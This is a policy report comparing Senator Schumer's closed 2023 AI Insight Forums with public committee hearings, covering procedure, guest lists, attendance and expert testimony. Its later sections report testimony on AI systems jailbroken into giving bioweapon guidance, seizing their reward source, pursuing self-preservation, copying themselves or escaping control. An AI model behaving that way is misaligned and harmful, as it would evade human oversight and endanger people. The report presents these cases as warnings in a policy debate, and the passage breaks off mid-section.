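# Senator Schumer's 2023 AI Insight Forums and public hearings as ways for Congress to hear about AI risk

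## What the forums were and how they differed from a public hearing

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed United States Senate meetings about artificial intelligence, held between 13 September and 6 December 2023. Senator Chuck Schumer of New York hosted them with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Schumer was then majority leader, the senator who leads the larger party and largely decides what the chamber votes on. The hosts invited company executives, academics, union leaders and advocates to talk about AI around a table while other senators and their staff listened. The eighth meeting, called the risk forum in this report, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

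Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December 2026, and he is due to become majority leader again in January 2027, so how senators should hear about AI risk is again a practical question. Congress normally hears from experts in committee hearings, and Schumer designed the forums to work differently.

### How a committee hearing works

The Senate does much of its detailed work in committees, groups of senators that each cover a field such as commerce or the judiciary and work on bills before the whole chamber votes. A hearing is a committee meeting at which those senators question witnesses. Committees use hearings to gather information, draw attention to an issue, check on government programs and investigate wrongdoing, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a set of short guides by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The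 committee's chair, who normally comes from the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing. Staff write the chair a memo on why the committee needs one, who might testify and the political considerations. If the chair agrees, the committee normally gives at least a week's notice.

Nobody can testify without an invitation. Staff look for candidates and often interview them first, and then the chair usually sends a formal letter. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees generally try to cover a range of views but are free to invite only people who hold a particular one. If most of the minority party's members on the committee ask, they may call their own witnesses on at least one day of the hearing. They seldom invoke this right formally, and the two parties usually agree on the list. A committee can also subpoena a reluctant witness, which it does mostly in investigations.

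Witnesses at a public hearing file written testimony at least a day ahead, and committees rarely limit its length. At the hearing, each witness gives a shortened spoken version, and then senators take turns asking questions. The order often alternates between the parties by seniority, and several committees cap each senator at five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn. Senators can follow up with written questions for the record, and the committee may print the answers with the transcript. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath when the subject is legislation, but oaths are more common in investigations and confirmation hearings. The Congressional Research Service guide to witness testimony describes these practices.

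Perjury requires an oath, but section 1001 of Title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to lie about a material fact whether or not the speaker is under oath. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists congressional hearings among the settings the statute covers.

### The open-meeting rule

Rule XXVI of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* requires every committee and subcommittee meeting, including hearings, to be open to the public unless its members vote to close it. One member must move to close the meeting, and another must second the motion. The members may then discuss in private only whether the subject qualifies for a closed meeting, and they must vote on the record in open session.

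The rule allows six grounds:

- national defense or confidential foreign relations
- the committee's own staffing and management
- matter that would accuse or disgrace an individual or invade someone's privacy
- the identity of informers and the details of criminal investigations
- trade secrets and some other confidential business information
- anything that other laws or regulations require to stay confidential

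Wanting a franker conversation is not one of the listed reasons for closing a meeting. The same rule requires committees to keep a complete transcript or recording of each meeting, unless a majority votes not to, and to post a transcript, audio or video of every open meeting online within 21 business days.

These requirements did not apply to the forums, because the rule covers only committees and subcommittees. The majority leader and three colleagues convened the forums without any committee's authority, so the rule, by its wording, did not require a vote to close them or a record of the discussion. The round-table format made no difference, since the rule applies to every committee meeting and the Congressional Research Service lists "roundtable" discussions among the formats committees already use. A committee holding the same discussion would have had to hold it in public or close it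 on one of the six grounds.

### From the SAFE Innovation Framework to nine meetings

Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Senate Democrats published the speech as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. It had two parts, one about the content of AI policy and one about how to arrive at it.

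The first part of Schumer's proposal was the SAFE Innovation Framework, a list of aims with no bill attached. Innovation was to be the "north star", and the letters of SAFE stood for four conditions on it. Security covered the misuse of AI by hostile states and rogue groups, and also the security of workers' jobs. Accountability covered issues such as the tracking of children, racial bias in hiring and the use of artists' work without payment. Foundations meant democracy, elections above all. Explainability meant that users should be able to find out in simple terms why a system gave one answer rather than another, which Schumer called perhaps the greatest challenge of all. He also described "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" as a real danger, but did not make it one of the four conditions. He included "guarding against doomsday scenarios" in the second part of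 the proposal, among the topics for the forums.

Schumer argued that committee hearings were essential but not sufficient, because AI was moving too fast, Congress had little experience of legislating on it, and experts were not even sure which questions to ask. He said senators would not come up with the right policies if they followed the usual format of opening statements and five-minute turns on unrelated points. He proposed putting developers, executives, scientists, advocates and workers, including skeptics, in one room and having them argue with each other. At an event in July, VentureBeat reported, Schumer said that senators and their staff would "just listen".

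Committees were to remain the main drivers of legislation and to keep holding hearings, and they did so alongside the forums all autumn. They had already held at least eight hearings on AI by the week before the first forum, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum*. On 12 September, the day before that forum, the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held one of its six public "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 (the oversight hearings).

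The June speech listed ten topics, which the hosts rearranged into nine meetings. They combined copyright with transparency, moved alignment from transparency to the doomsday session, and gave elections a separate forum. The dates, topics and numbers of invited participants below come from *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), which the news site Tech Policy Press updated throughout the series.

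| Forum | Date (2023) | Topic | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | General opening session | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact AI (finance, health and similar uses) | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Democracy and elections | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and explainability; intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
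| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and guarding against doomsday scenarios | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

### One forum, step by step

The hosts invited each forum's participants. Schumer told the news site Axios (2023) that he telephoned all 22 invitees to the first forum, including Elon Musk and the teachers' union president Randi Weingarten, and promised the AI critics among them ample time to ask questions.

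The hosts of the risk forum asked participants for written statements of up to five pages before the event, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). This limit was stricter than at a public hearing, where a witness can usually file a statement of any length. Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, took part in the forum and published his statement the same day.

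Schumer opened the forums with prepared remarks, which his office published. In the first set, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he told the legislators present that their job was to "listen and learn" and that the committees would take over from there. Each of the 22 participants then had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds led a group discussion, according to the Associated Press report by Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. At three minutes each, the statements would take more than an hour before any discussion started. Schumer also asked everyone who thought government should have a role in overseeing AI to raise a hand, and everyone did.

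Later forums seem to have gone to the hosts' questions sooner. At the risk forum, Schumer started by asking all seventeen participants for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", with thirty seconds or less for each reply. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, and p(hope) is the equivalent estimate for a good outcome. Miller reports that the group then spent an hour on risks and an hour on what to do about them. At the national security forum that afternoon, Schumer focused his opening remarks on competition with China, and the first few questions went to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

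Participants raised their hands to speak between the hosts' questions, and nothing guaranteed them equal time. At the fourth forum, several people in the room thought that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of airtime. Miller attributes this partly to the format, which let people speak more freely than a hearing does. Dominique Harrison wanted to say more about discrimination in banking at the same forum but ran out of time to raise a hand again.

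Schumer closed with more prepared remarks. In those for the second forum, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*, he conceded that the group had not covered its topics in as much detail as the hosts wanted. The hosts then spoke to the press, and a photograph in FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer's second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023) shows Young, Schumer and Rounds doing so on 24 October. Participants could talk too, and many did, which is how outsiders know about the thirty-second question.

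The meetings got shorter as the series went on. The hosts planned at least six hours for the first, split between a morning and an afternoon session. They did not expect everyone from the morning to stay, but asked those who left to send a senior deputy. The second took three hours, and the fourth, sixth and eighth took about two hours each. Seventeen people sharing two hours would have roughly seven minutes each, minus their share of the time the senators spent speaking.

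### Who could watch and who could ask

The first forum was open to all senators but closed to the press and public. Only the hosts could ask questions aloud. Axios reported, citing a copy of the schedule, that other senators could not speak. The schedule described this and all future forums as "a dialogue between experts". Other senators could submit written questions, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. Senators from both parties objected to these rules.

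Axios (2023) reported that Schumer told reporters that day that future forums could be open to the public. That did not happen. When the last two ended in December, Miller described all nine forums as private. The ban on questions may have softened by the third and fourth forums, where the experts "answered questions from attendees", according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*. The phrase does not specify who asked, though, and most attendees that day were staff because the senators were busy voting.

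### Forum and hearing side by side

Two of the six points in the table below need a word of explanation.

One difference from a public hearing is the record. The hosts kept no public transcript, so the record consists mostly of statements that people wrote before the discussions. Schumer's office posted these statements forum by forum. The office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen of the seventeen participants in the risk forum. The policy report that the hosts issued in May 2024 also links to the written statements in an appendix.

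The other difference is the legal duty to tell the truth. Miller mentions no oath at any forum, and without an oath the perjury laws do not apply. It is less clear whether the false-statements law applied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury*, within Congress that law covers only administrative matters, such as procurement, and investigations and reviews under the authority of a "committee, subcommittee, commission, or office of the Congress". The forums were not held under a committee's authority. The majority leader's office might count as an office of the Congress, and a forum might count as a review, but the wording does not settle either question.

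| | Public hearing | AI Insight Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who may watch | Anyone, unless members vote on the record to close it on one of six grounds | Senators and congressional staff |
| Who may ask | Every senator on the committee, in turn, and again in writing afterwards | The hosts, and participants among themselves; at the first forum, other senators only in writing |
| Who chooses the speakers | The chair and staff, usually together with the minority, which can insist on a day for its own witnesses | The hosts, two from each party |
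| Time per speaker | A short spoken summary, then rounds of questions, often five minutes per senator | Three minutes to open at the first forum; about seven minutes in all, on average, at the eighth |
| What record remains | Transcript or recording online within 21 business days; usually a printed volume with written testimony and later answers | Written statements of up to five pages, the hosts' prepared remarks, and what people told reporters |
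| Speakers' legal duties | Must appear if subpoenaed; material false statements are a crime, sworn or not; perjury applies under oath | Attendance voluntary; no reported oath; reach of the false-statements law unclear |

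## The arguments for and against closed doors

### The case for a closed round table

Schumer's case for the format rested largely on Congress's inexperience with AI. In a June speech transcribed by CSIS (2023), he said Congress was "starting from scratch". Senators choose the questions in a public hearing, so a committee that does not understand a subject may never ask about what matters. At a round table, a computer scientist will probably notice if a chief executive overstates what a safety test can show, which a senator with five minutes for questions would probably miss. Schumer also promised that the forums would do "years of work in a matter of months".

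The hosts gave another reason in the Roadmap, the AI policy report they published in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They wrote that AI does not fit neatly into any one committee's jurisdiction. At a forum, the senators who write laws on banking, weapons and copyright could all hear the same discussion.

Schumer's argument for closed doors was about candor. He wanted an "unvarnished" conversation among the guests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims 'some consensus' on AI legislation* (2023). He told reporters outside the room that he had got one, in remarks published as Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. Rounds told NBC News that closing the meeting would prevent "grandstanding" for the cameras and help lawmakers feel comfortable asking about a topic they might not know well. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit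 the Senate to advise on AI policy*, reports that Schumer also compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that put about $280 billion into semiconductors and research.

The best testimonial for the format came from a skeptic, Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis. Miller reports that she said after the first forum that she had expected "a nothingburger" but had "learned a lot". Her remark is good evidence that a crash course from experts can teach a senator something, but weaker evidence for secrecy, since she might have learned as much at a live televised round table.

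Support did not follow the usual political lines. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing critic of corporate power, saw nothing wrong with "having a dialogue and listening", according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023). Ted Cruz, a conservative who was then investigating Meta and Google, said senators should hear from everybody and then make up their own minds. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the oversight hearings, said he had met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, before Smith testified to his subcommittee.

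Senators often meet executives in private, usually with nobody there to contradict the executive. A closed forum that also includes the executive's competitors, a union president and a civil rights leader improves on that. Blumenthal's remark suggests this argument, which the critics never fully answered. Rounds made a similar point when he said that the guests "compete with one another".

### The case for doing it in public

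Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and a member of Schumer's leadership team, objected to letting executives lobby in private for rules that would protect their "near-monopolies". This is a worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to benefit themselves. Warren did not object to hearing from executives, but she told the Washington Examiner that the Senate already had a place to do so: "It's called a hearing." There, senators can ask tough questions, and witnesses sometimes testify under oath.

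Warren attended the first forum anyway, and afterward made a more practical complaint about its format. When a reporter asked whether she had been able to question Elon Musk about denying Ukraine the use of his Starlink satellites for an attack on Russian ships, she answered that the rules did not allow questions. She also thought the format had stopped senators from learning about each other. "There's no interaction," she told Raw Story. To write a bill that can pass, senators need to know where their colleagues stand, and they could not learn this in a room of sixty people listening in silence.

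Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, shared Warren's suspicion of the companies and refused to attend. He called the forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and said he would rather have the executives testify under oath. He wanted to ask what they were doing with people's private data. He thought the companies had taken the same approach to social media, offering to tell Congress how to regulate them in the way that suited them best.

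Other Republicans had less sweeping complaints. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee thanked Schumer for organizing the event but said Congress should do its business "in the sunshine". John Thune of South Dakota, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, called the event inefficient because committees were already holding hearings and drafting bills on the same subject.

The most detailed request for openness came before any forum had met. In June 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses national AI policies, and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, wrote to Schumer about closed briefings on AI that senators had already received. "The work of the Congress should be conducted in the open," they wrote, as quoted by VentureBeat. They wanted public hearings, and they wanted the Senate to record and publish any risks from AI systems that senators had identified. The groups argued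 that Congress should be more open about AI because it had become a priority.

*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), by two leaders of the Center, later described the rest of the letter. The letter asked Schumer to release the briefing materials, open future meetings to the public, and consider people whom AI policy discussions often exclude, especially those harmed by badly designed systems. Schumer's office did publish written statements from the forums, which met part of this request.

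The 9/11 Commission, before which Rotenberg testified in 2003, is a good comparison. It dealt with material far more sensitive than most of what chief executives said about AI, yet it held public hearings and kept an open record. Some useful conversations may still need to be private, and commissions hold closed sessions too, but the hosts should explain why all nine forums had to be closed, including those on copyright and the workforce.

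Hickok and Rotenberg now call the closed format "a consequential mistake", and they also blame it for some of the legislative failure that followed.

### The case against the guest list

Other critics objected to the guest list. Televising the first forum would have satisfied Blackburn but not Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. She wrote that this was the room to assemble "when your staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities", and doubted that anyone would choose it to understand what AI is and whom it serves. *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023) includes her comment and one from Triveni Gandhi of the software company Dataiku, who worried that Congress would again write rules to suit the largest firms because smaller ones were not there to object.

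Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the forum to legislators trying to address alcohol problems by meeting with beer distributors, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer's AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023). An AI researcher who asked for anonymity told Bloomberg Government that serious debate is hard in a closed room tilted toward corporations (*Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*).

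Young called this sort of criticism "unhelpful" and challenged Warren and Hawley to say who was missing. After the second forum, Justine Bateman, a writer and director, said that artists were missing. She pointed out that only one of the 43 people invited by then was an artist, the president of the Writers Guild of America. The hosts did better at the seventh forum, which covered copyright among other topics and included the musician Rick Beato and the chief negotiator of the actors' union. Most of the others who spoke for creative work there came from trade associations, unions or companies.

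The sharpest dispute arose when the hosts invited Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of Clearview AI, to the fourth forum. Critics accused the company of collecting images of people's faces without consent to train facial recognition software. Evan Greer, director of the advocacy group Fight for the Future, compared the invitation to "inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety", the Washington Examiner reported. Schumer did not respond to the paper's questions about the invitation.

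The discussion at the forum supports both sides in part. Ton-That described how Ukraine had used the software to identify Russian soldiers and how it had helped track down child predators. A labor leader replied that facial recognition also lets people spy on workers and unmask protesters. So the debate Schumer had promised did take place. But Greer was objecting to the status that an invitation confers, which a good rebuttal does not remove.

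### Who the Senate heard from

The guest-list critics were right about the first forum. According to Miller, about 60 percent of its guests were well-known figures from prominent technology companies, which would be about 13 of the 22. The later meetings were more balanced. Miller counted 108 attendees over the first six forums: 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and unions) and 14 from academia. Without the first forum, roughly 31 of the 86 guests, or 36 percent, came from industry. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who attended the fourth forum, welcomed the change but noted that the unbalanced meeting was the one most people saw.

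The guest list for the ninth forum, on national security, again favored industry. Ten of its 21 guests came from companies, an investment firm or a trade association, and an eleventh ran a consultancy. Miller identifies two civil liberties groups and one union as the only counterweights.

The nine lists add up to 165 places, but slightly fewer people attended because some came twice. Eric Schmidt attended the first and ninth forums, and Amanda Ballantyne of the union federation AFL-CIO attended the second and eighth. The heads of Palantir and the Aerospace Industries Association, who were at the ninth, also appear on a partial list of first-forum guests that the trade group CDIA compiled from news reports.

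How many of the 165 places went to people who work on catastrophic AI risk depends on the criterion. A strict one would count only people whose main work in 2023 was preventing AI from causing mass deaths or escaping human control. Five people seem to meet it:

- Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, at the second forum
- Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, at the risk forum
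- Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, at the risk forum
- Malo Bourgon of MIRI, at the risk forum
- Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, at the risk forum

On a strict count, specialists in AI risk filled five of the places at the forums, or 3 percent. A looser criterion would bring the total to ten, or 6 percent, by adding Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, co-founders of the AI company Anthropic; Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology; Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist; and Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project. Other guests also raised the subject, including Musk and Schmidt, who both talked about existential risk at the first forum. But on the strict count, a senator who missed the risk forum could hear from a specialist at only one of the other eight.

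### Public hearings had the same problem

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is relevant to whether public hearings would have produced a better mix of participants. It studied the six oversight hearings, which had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then used thematic analysis, labeling passages by what they claimed and grouping the labels into recurring themes.

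Leach found that industry witnesses repeatedly used three ideas, which senators also voiced. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer. The second is that its development is inevitable, so trying to slow it is pointless. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, is that American companies building AI are advancing American values against China's. She argues that these ideas, all voiced in public, made strict regulation seem impractical or unpatriotic.

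Her best example is a caveat that was lost between two hearings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not do this yet. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat.

Leach's evidence that senators got these ideas from industry is weaker. She pairs a remark by William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the AI genie is "out of the bottle" with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third. Leach also gives representative examples rather than counts, so it is hard to tell how much of the 15 hours these ideas took up. And she writes as a critic who holds that AI models copy rather than learn, and who treats belief in very large benefits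 as a misunderstanding to explain. A reader who thinks the benefits are real will interpret some of the quotations differently.

Leach's count of witnesses also needs correcting. She writes that industry representatives were "ten of sixteen participants", but her appendix lists 21 people. It labels eight of them only as tech industry, or 38 percent. Adding three with mixed labels, such as Bengio, makes 11, and adding two former industry employees makes 13, or 62 percent. The higher figures are a poor guide to how many people argued for the industry's position, because they include Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

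Even the low figure is close to the forums' 41 percent after six meetings. The categories don't match exactly, but the small gap suggests that making the forums public would not, by itself, have changed who got invited. At least six of Leach's 21 witnesses also attended a forum: Altman, Bengio, Russell, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, and the heads of two media trade associations.

The bigger difference was in time per witness, which averaged about 43 minutes at the hearings (15 hours for 21 witnesses, including senators' questions) and about seven minutes at the risk forum. Bengio and Russell both testified at the second oversight hearing, with only one other witness. People worried about catastrophic risk also had a larger share of the seats at these hearings. On the strict criterion, Bengio and Russell were two of the 21 witnesses, or about 10 percent, and William Saunders,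 a former OpenAI employee who appeared at the last hearing, might count as a third.

### How many senators listened

The forums' clearest advantage was the size of the audience at the first one. More than 65 senators attended at least part of it, far more than sit on any committee. Attendance then fell quickly. The figures below come from Miller, except the one for the second forum, which comes from VentureBeat, and the one for the fourth, which is an estimate a participant gave the Washington Examiner.

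| Forum | Senators at some part of it |
|---|---|
| 1, general | More than 65 |
| 2, innovation | About 20, including the hosts |
| 4, high-impact AI | About 10 besides the hosts |
| 5 and 6, elections; privacy | 11 besides the hosts, across both |
| 7, transparency and copyright | 5 besides the hosts |
| 8, risk | 2 besides the hosts |
| 9, national security | 5 besides the hosts |

Besides the hosts, the two senators at the risk forum were Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, both Democrats. Miller names 15 senators other than the hosts across the last five forums, and only one, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, was a Republican. This is awkward because the forums were supposed to build agreement between the parties.

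About 60 Senate staff members also attended the second forum, and the room for the risk forum was more crowded than usual with guests and staff. Staff do much of the bill drafting, so a well-briefed aide may matter more than a senator who attends for twenty minutes.

### Whether people spoke more frankly

Some of the hosts' claims about candor conflict with their own rules. Rounds wanted senators to feel comfortable asking basic questions, but at the first forum only the hosts could ask questions aloud. Closing the doors also didn't stop people from performing for the press. Hawley spent his time talking to reporters outside, and Musk stopped to talk to them too.

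The remarks that leaked from the first forum were also much like what the same people and companies said in public. An attendee told Fortune (2023) that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had opposed licensing for AI. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, had already told the first oversight hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, not "the technology itself". At the forum, Mark Zuckerberg brought up open-source models and Musk raised existential risk, and both made the same points to reporters. Nothing in these accounts clearly had to be said in private, but they are limited evidence because attendees would be least likely to repeat the frankest admissions.

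There is better evidence that the forums made the debate less hostile. The investor Marc Andreessen joined supporters of AI regulation at the second forum, a week after publishing a manifesto that appeared to equate such regulation with murder. Alexandra Reeve Givens, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the tension was "very visible in the room" but did not seem insurmountable. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, was surprised that the bitter public argument over open-source AI did not continue at the sixth forum. Young said in November that he too had expected more disagreement. The closed doors may have helped keep the discussions civil, or the hosts may simply have invited reasonable people.

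There was little consensus, at least at the start. Besides the show of hands for a government role, the attendee who spoke to Fortune sensed broad support for independent assessments of AI systems. Schumer told Roll Call (2023) that "no consensus emerged yet" on licensing, testing and other specific ways to regulate.

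## What safety researchers and their opponents told the Senate

### Two warnings before the risk forum

At the first forum, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told senators that he had asked engineers to test Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Anyone could download and alter its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Harris said that after some prompting the model had given detailed guidance on making a biological weapon. Press accounts based on two senators and another person familiar with the meeting describe a testy exchange between Harris and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. A test like this can show that a model's refusals fail, but not that the guidance would work or that an untrained person could follow it.

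Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, had agreed that Congress should engage with AI "to support innovation and safeguards". Harris seems to have published no written statement, but six days later, on the podcast Your Undivided Attention, he and his colleague Aza Raskin described what they had told the senators (*Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, 2023). The episode carries a correction because Harris wrongly said that OpenAI's older model GPT-3 could not find security flaws in code. Outsiders can't check his remarks at the forum in this way because it was closed.

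Max Tegmark attended the second forum, on innovation. In his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he divided AI into narrow tools, general systems that people can control, and superintelligence, which he defined as uncontrollable. He argued that the first two could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of, so the country would lose little by refusing to license the third. He also argued that early regulation protects an industry, noting that the United States authorized no new nuclear plants for over 30 years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

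Tegmark asked Congress for five things:

- independent audits and licenses before anyone deploys highly capable general-purpose AI or narrow AI in high-risk uses, with the burden of proof on the developer
- cybersecurity standards, and registration of large computing purchases and training runs
- a central federal authority for general-purpose AI
- liability for developers whose systems cause harm
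- more money for technical safety research

Tegmark's first request conflicts with his definition of superintelligence. He left open the possibility of licensing such systems once adequate safety protocols exist, but if they are uncontrollable by definition, no protocol could make one fit for a license. The discussion also frustrated him. He said afterward that he had tried to raise the "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence" and that another participant had shut him down.

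### Thirty seconds for p(doom)

The risk forum began at 10:30 a.m. on 6 December. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, announced that he and Young would lead the hour on risks and that Rounds and Heinrich would lead the hour on solutions. He wanted "concrete and sober terms" and asked everyone to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. The written statements, prepared before he spoke, compared it to electricity, motors, medicines and uranium.

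Schumer then asked his thirty-second question about p(doom) and p(hope). Outsiders know about the answers from interviews that participants gave to Miller. Malo Bourgon put his p(doom) in the double digits but saw little point in an exact figure. He said the odds of a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) and Russian roulette (about 17 percent) were all unacceptably high.

Stuart Russell rejected the question of p(doom), the probability of AI doom. He called doom a "decision problem" because people are choosing what will happen, not forecasting it like the weather. His objection matters in practice because a low p(doom) could come from someone who thinks AI is harmless or from someone who thinks it is very dangerous but expects governments to stop it, and these two people would give senators opposite advice.

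Russell also told Miller that several people had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited them. This is one participant's recollection, and nobody has published a list of the answers. The representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI also had a lot of money at stake, but both took catastrophe seriously in the statements they filed.

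Some skeptical participants suggested that AI companies were stoking alarm to achieve regulatory capture, but others told Miller that attendees quickly rejected the idea. Okezue Bell, president of the technology advocacy group Fidutam, said participants disagreed more sharply about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, should be the main worry. Young told reporters that there were "many gradations" between doomsday and safety and that Congress needed a way to measure them, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*.

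### Why three researchers feared losing control

Bourgon gave the starkest written warning. He expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive tasks soon, perhaps within a few years. Developers "grow" these systems by training them and do not understand why they act as they do, so he thought nobody could reliably make a smarter-than-human system want what people want. He argued that such a system could be dangerous without malice, just as humans have driven many species extinct without hostility because human goals conflicted with those species' interests. Bourgon said existing systems posed no existential threat, but that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment.

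The last step is the weakest. Not knowing a system's goals is a good reason not to give it power, but Bourgon supported the much stronger claim about extinction mostly with analogies.

He wanted a federal office that could license the most advanced AI development, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. He also asked Congress to have the executive branch explore moving all the most advanced AI hardware into a few monitored sites, with no exceptions for any country's military. Participants in the national security forum that same afternoon discussed how to expand military AI.

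In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) was more cautious about the odds. He called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", and conceded that nobody can be very confident about dangers that no laboratory has reproduced. He described three ways an AI could end up with harmful goals. Someone could tell it to put its own survival first. Its safety training could fail, as when researchers found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question. Or a system trained with rewards could come to value the reward itself and seize control of its source. Bengio also described a slower route, in which organizations hand more and more decisions to AI because checking them takes time that competitors don't spend.

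Bengio worried that owners could use even a perfectly obedient AI to dominate everyone else. This concern shaped his proposals, which would require developers to prove that a potentially dangerous system was safe before they fully trained or deployed it, much as drug companies must with new medicines. Regulators would have a one-way off-switch, and they would use the amount of computing power as a rough guide to which projects needed scrutiny, since they can't observe a model's behavior before it exists.

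He then suggested that several democracies fund nonprofit AI labs, so that if one AGI went rogue, the others could help defend against it. This proposal fits less well with the rest of his argument, because more frontier labs would mean more chances for the accident he feared, and he warned in the same statement against starting a race.

Russell (2023) argued in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that a machine can do great harm by achieving a badly specified goal, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He thought language models made this problem worse because they learn to imitate people and may absorb human goals that nobody can identify. Like Bengio, he wanted developers to bear the burden of proof. They would have to prove, at a minimum, that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. Regulators would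 remove any system that crossed one of these "red lines" from the market.

The rule on defamation, taken literally, would probably have banned ChatGPT, since Russell listed defamation among the things language models were already producing. He seems to have accepted that sort of consequence, and he expected the rules to force developers to do more research on making AI predictable.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered

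The two leading AI companies at the forum took the danger seriously but asked Congress for nothing specific. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, reported that the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. He saw a lot of room for growth because training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. He thought that making systems safe might be hard once they became about as intelligent as their designers, but that it might also be easy.

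Kaplan presented Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety levels loosely modeled on the rules for handling dangerous germs. The policy requires the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fall behind. Kaplan called such policies a possible prototype for regulation. Bourgon discussed the same policy in his statement and concluded that voluntary commitments were too weak to withstand the financial pressure to build more capable models.

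*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) described a new team that would track four kinds of catastrophic risk: tailored persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts autonomously. Mądry wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements. These would have helped senators, who had just heard estimates ranging from zero to double digits. He did not suggest that the law should require companies to measure anything or publish the results.

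### The doubters

In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) objected to phrases such as "God-like AI," which she thought encouraged panic. Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, compared AI to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared the collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. It did not, and she thought halting the research would have been wrong.

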